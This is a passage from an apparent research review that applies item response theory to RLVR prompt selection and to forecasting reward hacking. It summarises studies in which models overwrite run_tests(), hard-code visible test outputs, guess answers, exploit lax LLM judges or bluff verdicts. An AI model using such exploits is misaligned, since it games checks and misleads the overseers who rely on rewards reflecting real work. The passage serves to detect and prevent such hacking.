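The same rewards can also come from more frequent exploitation. In the example, false passes come only from rollouts that would otherwise have failed. If the respondent instead uses an exploit that always works in 20% of its rollouts, whatever its ability, and works honestly in the rest, the reward is still 0.2 plus 0.8 times the 2PL curve. Every reward in the table stays the same, but true success at θ = 2 falls from 0.95 to 0.76, and 21% of the passes are false instead of 1%. The verdicts alone therefore cannot show whether a policy exploits the reward only when it would otherwise fail or at a fixed rate across all rollouts.

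### Whether false passes depend on ability

The 3PL requires h to be constant, but some evidence suggests that it varies between models. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, audited 3,528 solutions that eleven models wrote to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They looked for correct answers reached by a shortcut, such as guessing or numerical search, instead of the derivation the problem was meant to test. One problem asked for six consecutive primes whose product was a particular 32-digit number. A model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tried nearby primes until the product matched. Some mathematicians would accept that method, so the count of hacks depends on what you think a problem is testing.

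Experts with doctorates labelled 300 of the solutions, and the researchers used those labels to calibrate a panel of three language models that judged the whole set. By the panel's count, hacking rose from 2.2% on textbook problems to 28.3% on competition problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam. Among the answers that earned credit, between 8.2% and 44.1% were hacked, depending on the model.

The audit gives each model's ordinary accuracy, R, and its accuracy when hacked answers don't count as correct, S. Rearranging the reward formula to h = (R − S)/(1 − S) then gives a rough estimate of h.

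| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy without hacked answers | Implied h |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 5.7% | 5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.6% | 15.8% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 33.1% | 13% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 44.0% | 40.4% | 6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 38.0% | 16% |

The other six models have values between 5% and 17%, and the three weakest are all near 5%. h combines how often a model tries a shortcut with how often the shortcut works, so the weak models' low values don't mean that they hack less. The two rates can move in opposite directions as a model improves. GPT-4.1 used a shortcut in 60% of its solutions and GPT-5.5 in 22%, but only 7% of GPT-4.1's shortcuts reached the right answer.

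Part of the apparent rise may come from how the answers were judged. The panel missed 39% of expert-confirmed hacks and wrongly flagged 17% of clean solutions. At that false-positive rate, a model with 48% accuracy and no hacks would seem to have 8 percentage points of hacked answers, which is most of the gap for GPT-5.5. The procedure also favoured the three models on the panel, including Gemini, because a model could not judge its own work and the other two judges had to agree before flagging it. The audit is therefore good evidence that answer-only checking rewards many shortcuts, but weaker evidence about how h changes with ability. It also tested finished models, and a policy in training could learn an exploit much more quickly.

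### What happens to each parameter

The next table shows the effect of h. In each case the task itself has a discrimination of 1.5, and the last column gives the 2PL curve that passes through the rewards at θ = −2 and θ = 2.

| Task | Chance that a non-solution passes | Fitted 2PL |
|---|---|---|
| Medium (b = 0) | 0.2 at every ability | a ≈ 1.1, b ≈ −0.9 |
| Very hard (b = 3) | 0.2 at every ability | a ≈ 0.2, b ≈ 5.4 |
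| Hard (b = 2) | Rises steeply, from almost 0 at θ = −2 to 0.5 at θ = 0 and almost 1 at θ = 2 | a ≈ 3.0, b ≈ −0.2 |
| Hard (b = 2) | Falls from 0.6 at θ = −2 to 0.1 at θ = 2 | a just below 0, no meaningful b |

Low difficulty is the weakest signal of an exploitable prompt, since most prompts with low estimated difficulty are simply easy. An exploit can even make a prompt look harder. In the second row, an exploit that adds passes at every ability raises the estimated difficulty from 3 to 5.4. The respondents all pass at rates between 20% and 35%, so the fitted line is almost flat and reaches a 50% pass rate only far outside the sample's range of ability.

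Difficulty is more informative when the developer has an independent expectation to compare it with. If a problem from the end of an olympiad paper has the same estimated difficulty as primary-school arithmetic, somebody should check its verifier. Predictions from a prompt's text are too inaccurate to provide that expectation for individual prompts, except perhaps in extreme cases. The format of the answer may be a better clue to whether a prompt is exploitable. Ren and colleagues found a hack rate of 42% on the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam but 16% on PHYBench, a set of very hard physics problems. They suggest that whole numbers are easier to guess and check than the formulas required by PHYBench, though they did not test this explanation separately.

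Low discrimination is somewhat more informative, because a constant floor always flattens the curve. But ambiguous wording and a wrong reference answer flatten it too. A flat curve is therefore a reason to inspect the prompt, but it shows only that something other than ability decides who passes.

A prompt can have high discrimination and still be exploitable. In the third row, the exploit takes some skill to find, as overwriting a test file would, and nearly every respondent of above-average ability has found it. A respondent at θ = 1 solves the task 18% of the time but gets the reward 96% of the time. The fitted slope is twice the task's own slope, and the floor is close to zero. By the usual standards of testing, this would be an excellent item, and a rule that selects the most discriminating prompts would rank it near the top.

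The guessing parameter has the closest mathematical link to exploitation, but it describes only what happens at low ability, so it misses the skilled exploit in the third row. A high value can also have innocent causes, such as memorised answers. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, the effect of including a guessing floor varied by benchmark. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the floor cut the average error in estimated ability from 0.078 to 0.064. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with no answer options, it raised the error from 0.132 to 0.150, though with fewer questions per model. A better fit with a floor is therefore poor evidence of an exploit.

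Training makes c still harder to interpret. If a policy discovers an exploit at step 600, the prompt's floor changes at that step, but a curve fitted to checkpoints from the whole run has only one c. Later checkpoints usually also have higher ability, so the fitted curve may show the jump as a steep slope and leave the floor at zero, as in the third row.

### When the ability scale measures hacking

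All of this assumes that the ability estimates are accurate. But they are fitted to the same table of verdicts, so if enough prompts are exploitable, the estimates will partly measure hacking.

For example, suppose a pool contains 60 prompts with the same leak and 40 sound ones. Two checkpoints can each solve half of any set of these tasks, but the second has also learned the exploit. The first checkpoint passes 50% of the pool. The second passes all 60 leaky prompts and half of the sound ones, or 80% of the pool, so the item model assigns it a much higher ability. The leaky prompts look highly discriminating because their pass rate rises from 50% to 100% as estimated ability rises. The sound prompts look defective because their pass rate stays at 50%. A developer who removed the prompts that look defective would keep only the leaky ones.

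Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, fitted latent abilities to results from a public leaderboard and found a dominant factor that seemed to be a proxy for the number of parameters. A latent ability is whatever best explains the differences between respondents. Checkpoints of one run are all the same size, so the ability fitted to them could reflect skill or the spread of an exploit.

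The two-stage fit described earlier fixes this by estimating ability only from anchor prompts, whose verifiers the developer trusts. In the example, the 40 sound prompts would show that the two checkpoints have equal ability, so ability could not explain the jump from 50% to 100% on the leaky prompts. The benchmark audit chose its first-stage prompts by whether stronger models did better on them, but here that rule would choose the leaky prompts. Choosing anchors for RLVR therefore requires evidence from outside the table, such as a large set of hidden tests or a careful reading of accepted solutions.

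A leaky anchor also measures ability less precisely. Under Peh and colleagues' formula, an item with a floor of 0.2 keeps two thirds of its information about respondents whose ability equals its difficulty. An item with a floor of 0.5 keeps one third, so it would take three such items to give as much information as one without a floor.

Once abilities are fixed, subtracting each predicted pass rate from the observed one leaves a residual. Prompts that share an exploit should have residuals that rise and fall together. Psychometricians call the correlation between two items' residuals Q3. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* computed Q3 for five benchmarks and found an average close to zero. Between 0.2% and 2.1% of question pairs had an adjusted Q3 above 0.20, which the paper suggests is due to shared templates or overlapping topics. In a training pool, a cluster of coding prompts with high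 Q3 might likewise share a topic, or it might share a badly written test harness. Reading a few accepted programs would usually show which.

### Comparing the reward with a stricter check

An item shows differential item functioning (DIF) when people of equal ability from different groups have different chances of passing it, perhaps because its wording favours native speakers. Test makers detect DIF by matching people on ability and comparing the groups' results on the item.

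The same logic works for exploits if the developer keeps the respondents and changes the scorer. The developer fixes abilities on the anchors, then fits the prompt's curve twice, once to the rewards and once to the results of a stricter check, such as hidden tests. The two curves should agree on a sound prompt, apart from noise, but on an exploitable prompt the reward curve lies above the strict curve by (1 − S)h.

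Comparing the reward curve with the strict curve finds cases that the separate parameters miss. For the skilled exploit in the third row of the table, the reward curve is centred near θ = 0 and the strict curve at θ = 2. The comparison also distinguishes the policy that exploits the reward only when it cannot solve the task from the one that does so routinely, since their true success rates differ at high ability.

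For a single respondent, h can be estimated without fitting a curve, as the fraction of strict-check failures that the verifier accepts. In the first example, 64 rollouts at θ = 0 would include about 32 failures, of which the verifier would accept about six, giving an estimate near 0.2 with a standard error of 0.07. At θ = 2 there would be only three failures, so the estimate of h would be very imprecise. Strong respondents therefore need many more rollouts, unless they hack so often that true success is low.

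Everything depends on the quality of the strict check. If the hidden tests also lack lists with repeated numbers, the careless sorting program passes both checks and the gap is zero. The opposite error creates gaps on sound prompts. With the 17% false-flag rate from the science audit, a strong respondent that honestly solves 95% of its rollouts would seem to have 16 percentage points of false passes. The developer can guard against this by running the strict check on several solutions that are known to be correct. (An overly strict verifier causes a related problem in the reward curve: if it rejects 10% of correct solutions, the curve levels off near 0.9, however able the respondent.)

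*OPD Before RL* (2026) contains a simple version of the comparison. In the training it describes, a language model judge scores each response against a rubric, or list of criteria. As one run went on, more responses claimed to satisfy the rubric but left out the derivation or explanation it asked for, and the judge could still score them highly. The researchers regraded such responses with instructions to ignore the claims and quote supporting text for each content criterion marked as satisfied. They found these responses by searching for suspicious phrases, so a response that exploited the judge with different wording kept its original score. A developer who wants a strict curve should apply the strict check to a random sample of rollouts as well.

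Another useful comparison is between the same model's results under different instructions. Ren and colleagues told three strong models not to use shortcuts and allowed them to say that they could not solve a problem rigorously. Between the standard prompt and the strictest version, the share of hacked solutions fell from 22.3% to 6.9% and accuracy from 41.5% to 33.3%. Accuracy without hacks fell much less, from 34.7% to 31.3%. A training prompt whose pass rate falls sharply under such an instruction is worth inspecting. But the instructions also discouraged some honest work. In physics, where few of the hacks had earned credit, requiring the models to state a planned derivation first cut accuracy without hacks from 26.7% to 20.9%.

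Where no stricter check exists, ordinary DIF analysis can still compare training runs. The Mantel-Haenszel procedure, which Peh and colleagues describe for groups of people, sorts respondents into bands of equal total score and pools the odds ratios across the bands. For RLVR, the score should come from the anchor prompts. Suppose two runs with different seeds each attempt a prompt 64 times in each of two ability bands. In the lower band, run A passes 16 times and run B 40 times. In the upper band, they pass 40 and 56 times. The pooled odds of passing are about 4.6 times as high for run B, although the anchors show equal ability. Run B may have found an exploit, or it may have learned something legitimate that helps with this task. The statistic doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but it narrows the rollouts that need reading to those from one run on a few prompts.

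### Measuring the floor directly

A developer can also measure part of the floor without fitting an item model, by attempting the prompt in a way that should fail. Kimi Team's *Kimi k1.5* (2025), which describes the training of a reasoning model, gives an early example. The team noticed that some complex problems had simple, easily guessed answers, so a model could be right despite invalid reasoning. They excluded all multiple-choice, true/false and proof questions. For general question answering, they asked a model to guess the answer without reasoning steps, and removed the prompt if any of eight guesses was correct.

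In item response theory, a model that isn't allowed to reason is a weak respondent, and the filter tests whether its pass rate is above zero. By the formula given earlier for catching rare exploits, a filter that allows eight attempts would remove 90% of prompts with a guessing rate of 0.25, as in blind guessing among four options, but only 34% of those with a rate of 0.05. The team reports that eight attempts remove most of the easily hacked prompts, but gives no figures for the number removed or the effect on training. The filter probably also removes some sound prompts, since a capable model can solve easy problems without writing out any steps.

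Peh and colleagues provide statistics for deciding how many attempts are enough. After n failures and no successes, the upper 95% confidence limit on the success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Eight failures therefore show only that the guessing rate is below 0.31. It takes 29 failures to show that the rate is below 0.10, and 59 to show that it is below 0.05.

They also define the floor as the success rate of the strongest strategy that doesn't use the target skill, so testing one strategy gives only a lower bound. Guessing is a sensible strategy to test in mathematics but nearly useless in coding, because a wrong program rarely passes by luck. The corresponding test in coding is to write bad programs on purpose, such as one that hard-codes the visible outputs, one that returns a constant and one that ignores repeated numbers. If the verifier is deterministic, running each program once shows whether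 the verifier accepts it, but not how often the policy would write it. Each version of a prompt needs its own test, because superficial changes that make no difference to people can change how well an AI system does without the target skill.

Another option is to avoid question formats that are easy to guess. *FEVO* (2025), a project to train models for financial reasoning, treats single-choice and multiple-choice questions as a reward-hacking risk because they have so few possible answers. Its reinforcement learning set contains 32,000 open-ended questions instead.

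### Finding faulty questions with item statistics

The strongest evidence that response patterns can locate bad items comes from benchmarks, where a model is commonly summarised by its average score. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu et al., 2025) proves that if this score contains all the information about ability, and responses are locally independent, the data must follow the Rasch model. Results on any two questions should then correlate positively across models. A question that correlates negatively with many others conflicts with these assumptions and may be faulty.

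For each question, they averaged its correlations with all the others, using a coefficient designed for pass-or-fail data. They then gave experts the 50 most suspicious questions from each of nine benchmarks. In the best case, the experts confirmed faults in 42 of the 50, a precision of 84%.

That figure is the highest among the nine benchmarks, and it needs a base rate for comparison. The researchers examined the first 100 questions of GSM8K in order and found about 30 invalid, so a random sample of 50 from that benchmark would contain about 15 invalid questions. The method also misses some invalid questions. On GSM8K it found many early in the ranking, but its success rate then fell quickly, and each of the three statistics tested missed some that the others flagged.

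For RLVR, the type of fault matters more. Over 90% of the invalid questions in that GSM8K sample had grading problems, typically a checker that rejected a correct answer because of its format. One accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". This is the opposite of an exploit, where a checker accepts a wrong answer. Rejecting correct answers produces a negative correlation when stronger models are more likely to use the rejected format.

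A few of the faults gave models credit for the wrong reason. Some multiple-choice questions included "All of the above", which many models tend to choose and which was usually correct, so those models did unusually well on hard questions. On some prompts in a safety benchmark, responses could pass by giving generic advice and a perfunctory recommendation to consult a professional. Another prompt from that benchmark used "bird" as slang for a woman, but models that wrote about actual birds scored better.

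These examples suggest that the statistics would catch a prompt that weak respondents exploit more than strong ones do, as in the last row of the table of fitted curves, because its correlation with other prompts will be low or negative. If strong respondents exploit it more, the correlation will be positive and the prompt will pass the screen. A sound prompt may fail the screen because it tests an unusual skill, since Truong and colleagues show that negative correlations can arise without any fault when questions depend on different abilities.

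Getting a suitable sample of models is another obstacle. One recommendation is to use 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, because precision on GSM8K rose with both the number and the variety of models. Checkpoints from a single training run are much more alike than models from different organisations. A developer could screen the prompts with outside models before training, which would find many broken verifiers, but those models might never use the exploit that the policy later discovers.

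### Item parameters as predictors of hacking

None of these studies tests whether a prompt's difficulty, discrimination or guessing parameter predicts that a policy will learn to hack it, and we found no published study that does. The closest work on prediction, *SimHack* (2026), ranks training prompts by how strongly hacking on one is estimated to increase hacking on others, and does not use item parameters.

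A direct test would use coding prompts that have both a small test suite for the reward and a much larger hidden one. Researchers would fit the item parameters to rewards collected before training, then train a policy on the same prompts. They would use the hidden tests and read some of the programs to identify which prompts the policy learned to hack. They would also need to control for each prompt's initial pass rate, because a weak policy's pass rate already reflects the guessing floor. The parameters would be worth fitting only if they predicted hacking among prompts that started with the same pass rate.

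## Forecasting which prompts will spread reward hacking

Before training starts, a developer can sample rollouts on every prompt and record how often the policy solves it, hacks it or fails. In 2026, several teams tested whether such records predict what happens during training. Most tried to predict when hacking would take over a run, or which exploit would take over first. *SimHack* also estimated how much each prompt contributes to the spread of hacking.

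### Simulating a run prompt by prompt

*SimHack* uses data from 325 GRPO runs that trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters on LeetCode programming problems. The runs covered 33 recipes, each a combination of starting policy, prompt order, learning rate, number of rollouts per prompt and similar settings.

Every run had one of two planted loopholes. In the "overwrite" environment, with 992 problems, the prompt says that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution but never shows that function. The policy can write its own version that approves any solution. In the "lazy" environment, with 950 problems, a program earns full reward if it passes the examples in the prompt, so the policy can hard-code their outputs.

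A detector labels each rollout as correct, hacking or other. In the lazy environment, a program counts as hacking only if it passes every example and none of the remaining tests. The careless sorting program for the second-largest prompt would count as "other" because it works on any list whose largest number appears once. The overwrite labels are broader, so even a correct solution counts as hacking if it comes with a rigged run_tests(). The onset of hacking is the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hack. If a run never reaches half, its last step counts as the onset.

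The simulator represents each prompt by three probabilities (correct, hacking and other), estimated from rollouts sampled before training, and doesn't use the policy's weights. At each step it draws simulated rollouts for the scheduled prompts and uses them to update the probabilities on all prompts. It does this by adding offsets to the log-odds of correct and hacking relative to other. For example, if a prompt starts at 20% correct, 1% hacking and 79% other, adding 2 to the hacking offset raises hacking to 7%, and adding 4.6 raises it to 50%. A hack that starts ten times rarer, at 0.1%, needs an offset of 6.9 to reach 50%, which is 2.3 more.

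The imaginary batch determines how far the offsets move. Each rollout gets a weight that imitates its GRPO advantage. Each combination of prompt and behaviour also has two learned lists of numbers, one for how it influences other prompts and one for how it responds to them. For example, multiplying the influence list for hacking on prompt 12 by the response list for hacking on prompt 700 gives the effect of a reinforced hack on prompt 12 on the hacking offset of prompt 700. One part of this effect adds to the existing offset and another part scales it. The researchers fit the lists to a few real "reference" runs so that the predicted probabilities match the recorded behaviour at each step. After that, simulating a new recipe 100 times takes almost no compute and gives a spread of possible onsets.

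### How close the forecasts came

For the main test, the researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, all with the same recipe. They then forecast the onset of reward hacking in the 4-billion-parameter model under eight recipes, and trained that model ten times with each. The predicted median onset was wrong by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets across recipes was 0.85.

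For comparison, using five real runs of each recipe to predict the median of the other five gave an average error of 23.5% and a rank correlation of 0.67. The simulator did better than the five real runs, which is impressive but also shows how much onset varies between identical runs.

At the lowest learning rate, both methods had an error of exactly zero, probably because no run reached onset and all of them received the same final step. Including that recipe lowers both average errors. Without it, they are 12.9% for the simulator and 26.9% for the five real runs. The simulator's advantage nearly disappears for a more cautious forecast, the step by which a fifth of runs have reached onset. Its score on the paper's loss for that forecast was 0.079, against 0.083 for the five real runs.

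The researchers also used the simulator to choose four prompt orders from a set designed to delay hacking, then trained policies on them. Hacking began 96.6% later on average than with four baseline orders, and the policies produced 4.7% more correct, unhacked programs before it began. The baselines were a random order and orders that put hack-prone prompts first, hack-prone prompts last, or easy prompts first. At least one of these looks like a poor choice from the start, so the gain over a random order alone could be smaller.

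Reward hacking began earlier when training started with easy prompts than with many other orders. *SimHack* suggests that this is because the hard prompts are left for the end, when few correct rollouts compete with the hack. Hacking also tended to begin earlier with more rollouts per prompt, presumably because a larger sample is more likely to contain a rare hack.

Excluding the sampling needed to estimate the starting probabilities, the reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with 49 for one run of the larger model, so they save compute once a developer wants to compare three or more recipes. For the overwrite environment, the researchers estimated the starting probabilities by sampling 1,024 rollouts on each of 992 prompts, about a million in total. A normal training step used 256 rollouts, and runs of the larger model averaged about 200 steps, so the initial sampling generated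 as many rollouts as about 20 runs. A developer needs to do this sampling only once per starting policy.

These forecasts cover new training recipes applied to prompts used in earlier runs. The simulator learns a prompt's influence from runs that trained on it, so it cannot predict the influence of a prompt added later. It also needs a detector that recognises the hack, and the evidence covers only two planted loopholes and fairly small models.

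### Why the most hacked prompt may not be the most influential

*SimHack* ranks prompts by the additive part of the learned effect, β, which measures how strongly reinforcing a hack on one prompt raises hacking on the others. In the lazy environment, faulty programs that happened to fit the examples were fairly common at first and blatant hard-coding was much rarer, yet hard-coding came to dominate training. The top-ranked prompt asks for the number of ways to colour a grid, and the program shown for it returns stored answers for three grid sizes and 0 for all others.

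GRPO's arithmetic explains part of the gap between frequency and influence. Suppose a share f of the rollouts on a prompt are hacks that pass, and the total pass rate, including correct solutions, is R. With simple pass-or-fail rewards, the advantage that goes to hacks, averaged over all rollouts on the prompt, is

f √((1 − R)/R)

If only hacks pass, the signal is 0.3 when the policy hacks 10% of the time, 0.5 at 50%, and 0.3 again at 90%. At 100%, every rollout in the group gets the same reward, so the signal is zero. Training on a prompt that the policy nearly always hacks therefore adds little further hacking. Correct solutions also weaken the signal. If 10% of rollouts hack and another 60% are correct, it falls from 0.3 to 0.07.

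The rest depends on whether the hack works on other prompts. A rigged run_tests() works on all 992 overwrite problems, while a lucky constant works on only one. Because the model uses the same weights for every prompt, learning to rig run_tests() on one changes its behaviour on all of them. The formula doesn't account for this, so the simulator has to learn it from real runs. The published tests with real training covered the prompt orders. The ranking would need its own test, such as retraining without the top prompts.

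Hacking may spread much more slowly when prompts have different loopholes. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit for *Investigating reward hacking*. Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to hack them very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked for hacks. The researchers then fine-tuned models on 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. Without being asked to hack, GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, exploited about 25% of the new cases, while Qwen3 32B exploited fewer than 5%. Hacking took over many of the *SimHack* runs, which also used Qwen3 models but gave every prompt the same loophole. Influence estimates from a pool with one shared loophole may therefore exaggerate how much hacking would spread in a pool with many.

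### Does a higher initial hacking rate bring earlier onset?

*SimHack* found that a policy that hacks more before training can take much longer to reach onset than one that hacks less. Changing the training recipe also greatly affected when the same starting policy reached onset. These results seem to contradict *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a report from Prime Intellect, a company that sells AI training, which found that a hack's initial frequency can predict its emergence.

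In those experiments, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote stories about an ancient forest and received a hidden bonus for using one word. Each run rewarded a different word.

| Rewarded word | Share of stories containing it before training | Steps until half contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
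| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

Above about 1%, each doubling of the initial frequency brought the hack forward by three to five steps. Below that the pattern is irregular, perhaps because the frequencies are rough estimates. All six frequencies are multiples of 1/640, which suggests a sample of 640 stories in which "Tuesday" appeared once and "copper" twice. "Tuesday" had still reached 47.7% by step 100, so its rarity delayed the hack but didn't prevent it.

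These findings are largely compatible, and both indicate that the initial hacking rate is useful for forecasting but not sufficient on its own. Prime Intellect kept the policy, prompt and recipe fixed and varied only the hack, while *SimHack* compared different policies and recipes. A higher initial rate can speed up a hack when other conditions are fixed but still be a poor guide when they vary. Prime Intellect found the same when it kept the hidden word fixed and changed how strictly it graded the visible writing task. Hacking took over after 38 to 77 steps, depending on the grading. The simulator still uses every prompt's initial hacking rate as its starting point.

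### Acceptance and difficulty

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics, with a language model as the judge. Such judges sometimes accept a response that consists only of "{" or "Thought process:". For each of 14 such patterns, they calculated what they call exposure, which is the number of rollouts in a step multiplied by the share that contain the pattern and by the share of those that the judge accepts. If 1.5% of 256 rollouts contain a pattern and the judge accepts 60% of those, exposure is 2.3 rewarded hacks per step.

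Exploitation took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs, and each time the pattern with the highest exposure was the first to do so. Predictions based only on the judge's acceptance rate would have been correct in 6 of the 12, and those based only on frequency in 2. Six further runs tested two competing patterns, one more frequent and the other more often accepted. Lyu and colleagues recorded their predictions in advance, and those based on exposure were correct in all six runs. Exposure did not predict later takeovers, in which a pattern that the judge accepted more often sometimes replaced the first winner.

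The researchers had planted these habits by fine-tuning. The original policy produced the patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, and no run without planted habits was exploited within 300 steps. The experiments are good evidence about which of several available hacks becomes dominant, but weaker evidence about whether hacking starts in an ordinary run.

Exposure, summed over all the ways a wrong response can pass, equals (1 − S)h, the gap between the item's reward curve and its strict curve at the policy's current ability. Because this gap is a total, we can't use it to distinguish one exploit that the policy uses repeatedly from many unrelated mistakes.

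Difficulty also mattered. Lyu and colleagues used a hard pool, where the untrained policy had solved each problem once or twice in eight attempts, and an easy pool, where it had solved each problem five to seven times. All the exploitation happened on hard problems. An accepted hack receives a small advantage on easy problems because most of the group already passes, and the advantage was about 2.6 times as large on hard ones.

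Prime Intellect instead concluded that moderately difficult tasks resist hacking best and that very easy ones encourage it. When the visible task was so easy that the model always passed, the hidden word became dominant after 47 steps, compared with 58 under the standard grading. The reward formulas probably explain the different conclusions. Prime Intellect added the hidden bonus to the visible score, so once every story passed the visible checks, only the bonus made their rewards differ. With a pass-or-fail verifier, a policy that already passes gains no extra reward by hacking. Most RLVR prompts use this kind of verifier, so their risk lies mainly with hard prompts.

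Whether a shortcut tends to accompany good answers also matters. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a judge known biases, such as a preference for self-praise, and trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against it. Hacking appeared in six of eight settings, between step 68 and step 478. For the first 60 steps of each of these six runs, they compared the odds of the shortcut among successful responses with its odds among unsuccessful ones. Hacking began by step 116 where the odds were about equal, but after step 450 where the odds among successful responses were only about half as high. They suggest that training reinforces a shortcut along with the good answers that contain it. The evidence comes from only six runs, and the measure needs data from early training, so it is better suited to warning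 of hacking during a run than to predicting it beforehand.

### When the initial rate is close to zero

Many policies start with a hacking rate too low to measure. If 1,024 rollouts contain no hack, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%. EleutherAI tried to estimate such low rates with importance sampling, which means sampling from a process that hacks more often and then correcting for the difference in probability. It started the model's reasoning with text from a copy fine-tuned on exploits, but early in training the estimates were too low by orders of magnitude.

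The arithmetic puzzle of Khalifa and colleagues shows how misleading such small rates can be. A model could earn the reward by solving the puzzle, altering its numbers or editing the test file. When the researchers trained eight models on it directly, only two learned to hack. They then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, keeping every solution that passed the tests. About 1.2% of these were hacks, which o4-mini had produced without being told to cheat.

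After this fine-tuning, all the models still hacked at a rate near zero. During reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B's rate rose to 96%, while Llama 3.1 8B's stayed close to zero. Removing the hacked solutions before fine-tuning kept the Qwen model's rate near zero throughout the same reinforcement learning, which is strong evidence that those solutions caused its hacking.

In another experiment, Khalifa and colleagues kept the fine-tuning set at 2,000 examples and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them hacks. All three small models tested hacked later when 5% of the examples were hacks than when 10% or 20% were. The examples may also have taught a particular way to hack. The fine-tuned Qwen model hacked almost entirely by editing the test file, whereas a 3-billion-parameter model that had learned to hack without fine-tuning always changed the target number. A developer who knows where the fine-tuning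 data came from therefore has useful information that a pass rate cannot provide.

Asking the policy about hacks can also reveal differences that its behaviour does not yet show. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) showed checkpoints of a coding model a fixed set of hacked programs and asked whether each program solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and why. Among checkpoints that hacked less than 5% of the time, those that did best on these questions were hacking 37% of the time 20 steps later, compared with 5% for those that did worst. In a separate branch, 80 steps with a sound reward cut hacking to 3%. When the exploitable reward returned, hacking reached 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. Checkpoints with similarly low hacking rates can thus differ greatly in how soon they begin to hack often.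 These forecasts require checkpoints from the run itself and a set of known hacks.

### A forecast from payoffs

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied a case simple enough for a formula. A policy reads a short program and labels it correct or buggy. If it labels the program buggy, it must supply an input on which the program fails, and it earns r if the checker confirms the failure. If it labels the program correct, it earns b without any check, so it always earns b for a bluff, which is labeling a buggy program correct.

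If the policy's attempts to show a bug succeed with probability p, and a confirmed bug earns a reward of r, the attempts earn pr on average. A bluff, which is an unchecked answer of "correct", earns b. The version of GRPO used here, which does not divide by the standard deviation, should therefore favour honest attempts when pr/b is above 1. One of the models had p = 0.735. With rewards of 1 for a confirmed bug and 0.8 for a bluff, its ratio is 0.92, so training should favour bluffing.

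They tested this rule on code, logic puzzles and school mathematics, in seven combinations of task and model. Honesty did not collapse in any run with a ratio above 1. It collapsed in most runs with a ratio below 1, but some runs just below 1 recovered because p rose during training. At a ratio of 0.95 on one of the logic tasks, all four runs with the checker recovered. All four collapsed when the researchers replaced the checker with random rewards that had the same average at the start but did not reward improvement.

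Before training on a harder logic task at 0.92, they also recorded a forecast that gave each of three runs a 4–13% chance of recovering. None did, although simply predicting that all three would fail would also have been right. All the policies had fewer than 4 billion parameters, and the payoffs were known exactly, which is rare for an accidental loophole.

The rule alone does not account for the way a prompt can promote hacking on other prompts even when its verifier makes no mistakes. When a program is correct, the answer "correct" deserves its reward, but reinforcing it also makes the policy more likely to give that answer on buggy programs. Bottman and Oblomkov removed the correct programs from the training set in one run with a ratio of 1.25. By step 10, the policy called 92% of buggy test programs buggy, compared with 26% when the training set included correct programs. But by step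 30 it also called every correct program buggy, so removing correct programs from training did not solve the problem.

### What separately fitted item parameters leave out

An item model can supply several inputs to these forecasts. Take the earlier prompt with a = 1.5, b = 0 and a verifier that accepts 20% of non-solutions. The formula for the advantage that goes to hacks gives a signal of 0.34 for a policy with ability −2, 0.08 at ability 0 and 0.002 at ability 2. The weak policy therefore gets about four times as much training signal toward hacking from the same flaw as the average one, and the strong policy gets almost none. Lyu and colleagues tested a score of this type, which combines exposure with the advantage a hack receives. It separated exploited from unexploited patterns slightly better than exposure alone, with an AUC of 0.993 against 0.974.

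An item model fitted in the usual way gives each prompt its own parameters but has no term for how training on that prompt affects the others. For example, two prompts could have identical reward curves and identical strict curves, even though wrong programs pass one because its tests lack repeated numbers and the other because the policy can write its own run_tests(). The second hack could spread to hundreds of prompts. A prompt about a correct program would have no gap between its curves, so its parameters would not show how training on it affects bluffing.

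Correlated residuals, measured by the Q3 statistic described earlier, recover some of this by showing which prompts rise and fall together. But Q3 is symmetric, so it can link two prompts without showing which, if either, drives the other. Testing that requires training runs that vary the order or choice of prompts, as in the reference data for the simulator.

Item parameters could still reduce the number of prompts that need this treatment, if they were related to influence. The *SimHack* researchers plan to release the labelled rollouts from all 325 runs, which could be used to check whether difficulty, discrimination or the gap between the curves predicts a prompt's β. That analysis would have to rely mostly on the rollouts from before training, because a 200-step run with 16 prompts per step uses each of the 992 overwrite problems only about three times, too few to follow a single prompt's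 curve through training.

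## Item response models compared with pass-rate filters for choosing prompts

Even with perfect verifiers, a developer would want to choose prompts carefully, because silent groups, in which every response gets the same reward, take as much compute to generate as useful ones. Most selection rules therefore select prompts that the policy sometimes passes and sometimes fails. Nearly all rely on pass rates, and a few use an item response model.

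### What the rules maximise

Suppose the policy passes a prompt with probability p and makes G independent attempts. All of them pass with probability pᴳ, and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᴳ. The chance of mixed rewards is therefore

U(p) = 1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

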